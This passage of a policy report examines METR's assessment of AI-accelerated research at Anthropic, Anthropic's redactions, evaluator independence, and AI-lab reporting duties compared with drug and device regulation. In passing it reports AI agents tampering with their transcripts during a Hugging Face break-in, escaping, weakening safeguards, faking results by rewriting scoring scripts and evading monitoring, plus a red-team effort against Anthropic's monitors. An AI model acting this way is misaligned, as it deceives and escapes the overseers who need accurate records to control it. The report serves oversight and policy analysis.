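In the main analysis, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not decisions such as which models to include or what to assume about how difficulty varies among a test's questions. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, the estimated acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1, which would mean almost none, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A choice that looks technical can change what a reader concludes, as with the cut-off dates in Merck's VIGOR trial.

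METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its progress look too slow in the wider comparison.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising. Mowshowitz reports a factor of at least 1.5 from the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 from the one for a later Haiku model. Including recent internal models raised the figure to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single large jump with Claude Mythos, a more powerful class of model, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR thought the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more likely.

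To test this, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. This version still shows a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one. The graph has so few models that an analyst could prefer either 1.6 or 1.9 and find a line that fits.

METR based its conclusion on both the index and the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought that together they supported a factor of about 2, but some disagreed. All of these figures apply to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

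### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as using more computing power, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

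METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives the best-developed rival explanation. Public scores show that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training may have given Anthropic the same benefit a year later. If so, people are crediting automated research with the effect of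 a new training method.

This theory partly fits METR's view of late 2025, since METR also thought that something other than AI had contributed at the start. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. Either a new training method or steadily more useful AI assistance could keep progress at a higher rate for a year, and the graph would look much the same. METR had reasons for favouring AI as the explanation, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them, so nobody outside can say how well they answer nostalgebraist's objection.

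METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

### Why staff reported a twelvefold speedup

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who enjoy a tool may be more likely to vote, and METR had already warned in its May review that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

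Even an accurate answer would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving twelve times as fast. A researcher who codes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run. One person told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. But they may have skipped many of those ideas before because they looked unpromising.

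Cotra argues that the two numbers are compatible, and that a doubling of overall progress would require a speedup of roughly tenfold for each researcher. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. Suppose that algorithms normally supply 60% of progress and computing power 40%. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double, since 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
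2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of the amount of work. Researchers must then work between 4 and 9 times as fast.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so faster research uses them up sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the speedup has to go on growing, perhaps to about 10 by now.

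The close match with the staff's twelvefold estimate is suggestive, but Cotra describes the result as very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second step, because a much smaller speedup would be enough if computing power for experiments matters less than researchers' work. The polls therefore add little to METR's estimate of a doubling, though they do not contradict it.

Earlier claims of this kind were already in dispute. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled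 researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic had also reported a fourfold gain in productivity from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a stricter reading of such claims. A fourfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay argued that AI was very unlikely to be that useful. Staff who vote for "12×" may well be thinking of the coding tasks they used to do by hand, and not of all their work.

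### What Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

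METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The section on bottlenecks may be the most serious redaction, because sceptics expect bottlenecks to hold back automated research. METR reported that it had found none at Anthropic, which bears directly on whether progress will keep accelerating. Readers have to take this finding on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

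Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded publicly after the assessment appeared. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that the information had commercial value and could help rival labs speed up their research.

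This is a serious argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing Anthropic's best methods would have sped it up. However, the facts most useful to competitors are those that explain why research has sped up, and readers need the same facts to judge METR's conclusion. A rule that removes whatever might help competitors will therefore tend to remove the best evidence. Anthropic also had a financial reason for secrecy, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Medtronic accepted much more openness when it gave Yale its trial data and agreed to have no say in how they were released.

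METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September, had already explained why such reliance is a problem. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could mark as true or false. An accountant's opinion is useful without the underlying invoices because accountants follow common rules. METR's team had no such rules, and its members did not all reach the same answer.

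An earlier METR project shows that redactions need not be so damaging. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. METR could still state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

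Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no assessment. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people the company did not choose read the full text.

### Misalignment and the monitoring of agents

METR's *Updates* page lists a 20 October review of another part of the August risk report, the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

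METR already had some first-hand knowledge of how Anthropic monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour. In March, METR had reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses.

An exercise of this kind lets an assessor collect its own evidence, because an employee who attacks a monitoring system can see directly where it fails. For the November assessment, METR instead had to rely on scores that Anthropic had recorded.

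### An assessor that needs an invitation

METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it uses free tokens and model access from the companies it evaluates, and it can examine what happens inside them only if they agree.

Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly has its own funding, but its operational independence is more doubtful. Under the arrangement announced there, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of sensitive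 findings.

In a September newsletter essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it had granted, and the two organisations were too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants.

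One member of the November assessment team, for example, had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed the conflict and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work. These precautions are sensible, but few people outside the labs understand how to train a frontier model, so labs and their assessors will often want to hire the same people.

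METR's published work seems independent of Anthropic. In May, METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. In November, the month Anthropic planned to sell its shares, METR said that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access during this period.

However, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It has to consider this each time it decides how strongly to word a complaint. Readers see only the final wording, and they cannot see which requests METR didn't make because it expected Anthropic to refuse. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could decline to invite METR back instead of disputing them in public.

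## What laws and voluntary agreements require labs to report about internal AI use

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to tell a state agency, in confidence, about catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice with some similar provisions, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. None of the four requires a lab to report what share of its research AI does.

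### California's confidential summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the agency in writing.

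The law does not specify what the summary must contain. A lab could apparently comply by writing a single page stating that it had assessed the risk and found it low, or by listing how many agents it runs, what they may do without permission and how often they have evaded monitoring.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't include faster research, so a lab would discuss automation in its assessment only if it thought automation made one of these incidents more likely.

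Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

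If nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under this last category, and only if it decided that its agents' tampering with their transcripts was deceptive and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A company would almost certainly not have to report an agent that rewrites a scoring script to fake a good result. As with medical devices, the company's own staff first judge whether an incident must be reported.

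The public learns little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, but it need not include anything from the summaries. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model to outsiders, but not when they only use it internally.

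When a company redacts a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could recover the missing passages later, but the law gives nobody a routine right to read them or to examine a lab's logs. A routine right of inspection let British inspectors find the reports that Roche had not assessed.

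The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The FDA could in principle fine a company more than three times as much for posting trial results a year late.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban might not cover Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", because the state would have to show that the statement misled readers about catastrophic risk, not only about the speed of research.

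In some ways, the law's protections for employees are stronger than its reporting duties. A company may not punish staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

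However, this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover telling outside evaluators. It might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October if they were dismissed for their contact with METR, though other employment laws might.

### New York's weaker second version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) started out tougher. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A separate section protected employees and contractors who raised safety concerns, and the act allowed fines of up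 to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It has no ban, audit requirement or separate protection for employees, and it caps fines at $1 million and $3 million.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the published framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk from models that get round oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, these reports are confidential too.

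New York requires faster reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of when it determines, or reasonably believes, that one has occurred. A company that is still investigating may therefore have to report before it is certain.

The New York regulator can also write new rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could try to require figures on research automation without waiting for another law. California's agency has no comparable power. Large developers will pay a fee towards the New York office's running costs, which might let it hire people who understand the reports.

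### The European code

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies to models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Before a company puts such a model on the European market, it must normally send the European Commission's AI Office a report describing how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they look for risks. No other instrument here comes as close to naming research automation. But the chapter requires only a description of how the model was used, not a measurement, and a lab that keeps a model for its own researchers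 may never have to write the report.

The Commission has stronger powers than either state. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues compared the code with the two state laws. They found that all three require developers to plan for risks from internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. They wrote a guide so that a company could satisfy all three with one report. The guide recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would be sooner than the state laws require.

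The difference matters because labs often use a model for weeks or months before they release it. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company started using a model the day after filing a quarterly summary and announced it six weeks later, the public would learn of it about seven weeks before the next summary was due.

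### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

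Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
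3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor therefore reports to the company's own board. These terms do not require the company to publish the findings or give them to the government. The accord does not name research automation as one of its areas, but an auditor testing controls on hacking would almost certainly have to examine the everyday work of a lab's agents.

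The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced a timetable. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and should have announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI.

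Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired on 31 December may have nothing definite to test against until the end of January, and the board could hold its first review before the auditor has tested any controls.

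People who audit technology companies have pointed out the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, since their firms could win the work, but the problem is real. If a company can choose any auditor and nobody else sees the report, an auditor who finds little will be cheaper and more convenient than one who finds a lot.

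### The four instruments compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code, safety chapter | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports on internal use | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds | Companies that sign and have models with systemic risk | Six companies |
| What they report | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Same | Risks and safeguards, and how they used the model to develop others | Whether controls work |
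| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | The company's own board committee |
| How often | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Same | When the model goes on the market, with later updates | No schedule |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
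| What the public sees | Framework, reports on released models, yearly incident totals | Framework and reports on released models | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Nothing required |
| Who may inspect | Nobody routinely | No audit, but the regulator can add reporting rules | The Commission can demand documents and test models | An auditor the company hires |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | None |
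| Protection for employees | Safety staff who tell authorities or certain colleagues | No section of its own | Companies promise not to punish staff who inform authorities | None stated |

### A lab whose agents run most of its experiments

Suppose a lab finds in October that AI agents now run 70% of its experiments, up from 20% in the spring. Nobody has been hurt, and no agent has escaped or deceived its supervisors.

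In California the lab has no incident to report. If it has assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal models, it must summarise that assessment in its next quarterly filing, but it can leave out the 70%. If it hasn't, it has nothing to summarise, although it may have broken its own framework by not doing the assessment.

If the framework a lab publishes under SB 53 included a threshold for research automation like the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the new finding crossed it, the lab would have to take whatever steps it had promised or risk a fine. But each lab writes its own framework, and SB 53 does not require it to include such a threshold.

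From January, the same lab would have the same duties in New York, unless the regulator had added to them. In the EU, the lab's next model report should describe how it uses the model for research, but the lab wouldn't have to give a number. If the agents use a model that the lab has never sold in Europe, the lab may not have to report. Under the White House Accord, the auditor might learn about the change while testing the lab's controls and mention it to the board.

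So no authority has a right to see the 70% figure. Drug companies, by contrast, must regularly send the FDA batches of reports, even when nothing in them is urgent.

### Whether current rules miss research automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that current mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They are right about indicators in both SB 53, which contains no measure of automation, progress or oversight, and the EU code's safety chapter, which mentions the automation of AI research but sets no measure for it.

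Whether the rules cover internal use adequately is debatable. SB 53 mentions internal use repeatedly and requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved it. But the law covers internal use only as a possible cause of catastrophe. A state official could read every summary a lab had filed and still not know whether AI did 5% or 95% of its research.

The computing threshold leaves another gap, because better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A model that does much of a lab's research could therefore fall below 10²⁶ operations and outside the summaries. The California legislature foresaw some of this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

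### Enforcement and the threat from Congress

These rules have barely been tested. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's has not taken effect, and the auditors under the accord have not started work. California's lawsuit over the escapes of OpenAI's agents may not settle what a lab must report about research automation when nothing has gone wrong, even if the state wins.

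Congress could also override the state laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to do so, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode both state laws without replacing them, American labs would have no duty under any of these instruments to tell an American authority about risks from internal use. The White House Accord would not change this, since its reports go only to the board, though its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

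### Arguments over new reporting duties

Opponents of new reporting duties can cite cost, secrecy and poor measurement. Cost is the weakest of these objections for the companies concerned, since they earn more than $500 million a year and several already collect such figures for their own use. Maheshwari and colleagues would also limit most reporting to the most capable or riskiest internal model, so a lab would not have to document every tool its staff try. Cost would matter more if lawmakers extended the duties to small developers.

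The need for secrecy is a more serious concern, and it was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. SB 53 deals with this by keeping the summaries confidential and limiting access to officials who need them. Confidential filing would protect trade secrets in figures on automation equally well, but the public would have to trust the officials who read them. The FDA's hidden device reports are a reason to be cautious about relying on that trust.

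The best argument for waiting is that measurement is still immature. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method. If a law required a single measure now, it might be a bad one, and companies would learn to make it look good. In a related complaint about the original RAISE Act, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The industry group TechNet also opposed an early version of SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

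Hochul's objection can also support more detailed rules. A company that has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk knows less about what the regulator wants than one that has to answer a fixed list of questions. The California legislature declared in SB 53 that the government needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient, but it let each developer decide what to put in its summary of internal-use risks.

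Some people inside the labs want more reporting. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote Chan, Winter and colleagues' article, which asks policymakers to consider standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. OpenAI has separately called for a requirement that companies track their progress publicly. Large labs may find such duties easier to accept because their rivals would face them too.

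Nobody can yet say reliably how much AI has accelerated a lab's research, so a legal duty to report a single number would produce false precision. But a lab can report which model its agents use, when it first gave them access to that model, what they may do without approval and roughly what share of experiments they start. If it had to report these facts in the same form every quarter, a regulator could see the share of experiments started by agents jump from 20% to 70%, even if both figures were somewhat wrong. New York's regulator can revise its rules as measurement improves, so it could start with these simple records and add harder measures later.

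## What the cases share, and where AI research differs from drugs and devices

In the medical cases, people outside the company exposed the failure, most of them by comparing two records of the same events. Outsiders have exposed the first failures in AI labs' reports in much the same way. But a lab holds almost every record of its own research, there is no agreed unit for measuring automation, and a lab may gain by either overstating or understating how much of its research is automated.

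### Where each report failed

The table shows the step of the reporting chain at which information went missing, arrived late or became misleading.

| Case | Step that failed | Who exposed it | What made this possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late device and drug reports | Submitted | Outside researchers | Public dates for each report |
| Deaths labelled as injuries or malfunctions | Classified | Outside researchers | Public written descriptions |
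| Hidden device reports | Published | Journalists | Their own inquiries, before the FDA released the files |
| Philips's foam complaints | Classified, submitted | FDA inspectors and journalists | Inspectors could read internal test reports |
| Roche's patient programme | Classified | British inspectors | Legal power to examine a safety department |
| Vioxx | Analysed | Journal editors | FDA data and a memo from a lawsuit |
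| Paxil Study 329 | Classified, analysed | Outside re-analysts | The original protocol and patients' forms |
| Unpublished antidepressant trials | Published | Outside researchers | The FDA's files on every trial |
| Missing trial results | Published | Outside researchers | Dates in a public registry |
| Harms left out of Infuse articles | Published | Teams hired by Yale | Patient data that Medtronic released |
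| Medtronic's lost Infuse records | Submitted | Journalists | Freedom of information law, for the full list |
| OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki | Submitted | Outside researchers | Anyone could read the wiki |
| Anthropic's February staff survey | Analysed | METR | Access to the unredacted report |
| Anthropic's August statement on acceleration | Published | METR | Access to the private version |

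OpenAI's success rates for its agents are not in the table, because no outsider has had the records needed to check them.

Companies found some of their own missing records, but usually after an outsider had started looking. BD searched its old service records after an FDA inspection. Genentech found another 1.2 million records after the first British inspection of Roche, and Medtronic's staff rediscovered the lost Infuse data while Yale's teams were at work. An inspection can therefore lead a company to find records that the inspectors did not find themselves. OpenAI may be an exception. It disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened safeguards, and no outsider is known to have found this first.

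Most of the discoveries depended on a second record that the company could not change without being noticed. Researchers compared a death label with the description beneath it, a journal article with the FDA's file, or a published outcome with the protocol. METR did the same when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

These cases are known because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how often reporting fails. Journalists don't write about a company that notices a misfiled complaint and corrects it within the deadline. Studies that counted every report are a better guide, and they found that 71% of device reports and about 90% of urgent drug reports arrived on time. Companies never hear of most drug reactions, but the table has no case that failed at the first step, when somebody has to notice the harm, because such events leave no record to study.

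### Witnesses outside the company

A nurse who suspects that a pump is faulty can report it to the FDA without asking the manufacturer. Few people do this, but their reports give the regulator a source of information that the company does not control.

An AI lab's experiments have no patients, so if an agent fakes a result, the people who could notice work for the lab or for an evaluator the lab invited in.

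Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that outsiders can estimate a lab's number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, and its use of computing power from spending. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that a company that supplies computing power might notice a large training run that the developer had not reported. None of this evidence shows whether a person or an agent designed the experiments.

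Agents sometimes affect people or organizations outside the lab, as they did at Hugging Face, and the victims can then complain. These complaints are the closest equivalent in AI research to a patient's report, but they cover only failures that affect someone outside the lab.

### No agreed unit of automation

An adverse event happens to a particular patient, so an analyst can count it. Counting still takes judgment, as with the label "emotional lability" in the Paxil trial. But medicine has standard dictionaries, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers have long experience measuring harms such as liver damage.

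AI research can be automated to different degrees. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as AI improving itself, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt at a standard list of a lab's research tasks. It rates more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them.

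Even with an agreed list of tasks, an average score could be misleading. Suppose two labs both score 2.5. At the first, AI does half the tasks alone and people do the rest without AI. At the second, people and AI share every task. No person takes part in about thirty of the first lab's tasks, so mistakes there are much more likely to go unnoticed.

A small change in the score can also matter more than a large one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a lab that has automated nearly everything except the choice of research direction. If AI took over that last task, the measures would barely change, but research could speed up dramatically. They propose 14 measures because no single one is enough.

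Some researchers doubt that a numerical limit would help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 said that the more concrete a limit was, the less it had to do with the danger people feared.

Incidents of misconduct by AI agents are easier to count than AI's share of research is to measure. If an agent sabotages an experiment, the lab can record the date, the model and the damage, much as a manufacturer records a device malfunction. Adverse event reporting is therefore a better template for reporting misconduct than for reporting AI's share of research.

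### Detailed logs that few people read

Medical records are often incomplete. The clerks on Roche's patient programme recorded deaths without enough detail to judge the cause, and at least a thousand pages were missing from the Paxil trial's forms. AI agents, by contrast, leave logs of their actions, intermediate results and often their written reasoning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider the agents' work easier to audit than the same work done by people.

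Logs help only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. Agents' written reasoning can be misleading, and some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in contained fake commands. Staff may also know less about the work than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen.

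This makes follow-up questions harder. A drug inspector who finds a strange entry in a patient's file can ask the doctor who wrote it, but an auditor who asks a researcher about an agent's entry may find that nobody at the lab can explain it.

### No approval to withhold

A drug company sends the FDA its trial data because it can't sell the drug otherwise. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's power to refuse leads companies to test more than they would without it. This power also affects their behaviour for years, since a company that will need approval for its next drug has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

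The regulator has less leverage over a drugmaker once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The many sponsors who never posted trial results also had little to lose by ignoring their legal duty to post them.

Labs do not need a license to use a model in their own research, and Bodkin and colleagues note that rules tied to public release do not address the risks of that use. The US government has, however, intervened over access to models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the White House invoked export controls after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut them down for weeks. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but considered this intervention worse, because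 the industry had no public standard for what made a model safe.

A regulator that cannot withhold approval has to rely on fines, inspections or goodwill to get a lab's records. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that large technology companies often treat fines as an ordinary budget item. Labs seem likely to treat California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation the same way.

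### Patents and trade secrets

A drug company can disclose its molecule because a patent stops rivals from selling it. A lab usually has less protection for a better training method, since a rival that reads about it can quietly try it. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's assessment.

Unreleased products also differ in the danger they pose. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug is unlikely to be much of a danger on the shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. Publishing how a lab stores and guards its models could therefore do harm in a way that publishing an old drug trial would not.

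But medical companies have trade secrets too, and the FDA treated even the number of adverse events in Medtronic's lost records as a trade secret. Measures of automation also differ in how much they would help a competitor. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate a breakdown of a lab's computing power as highly sensitive. They rate the share of research spending that goes to computing as only moderately sensitive, because it does not directly reveal techniques, and staff surveys as less sensitive still. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold only some of these figures from the public.

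### Which way a lab's figures lean

A drug company's count of harms is usually a minimum, but an AI lab's figures may be too high or too low. For example, a lab that reports agents doing 40% of its experiments may have overstated the share to impress investors or understated it to reassure regulators.

Whether companies are likely to overstate or understate automation depends partly on the measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publicise strong results on tests of research skill, because these results attract customers and recruits, and to leave out weak ones. But a company might hesitate to announce that agents working alone outperform teams of people and agents, because the news could raise fears about unemployment or loss of control. Researchers may play down AI's part in an important decision to protect their own reputations. A company may also understate automation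 in general if it fears government intervention.
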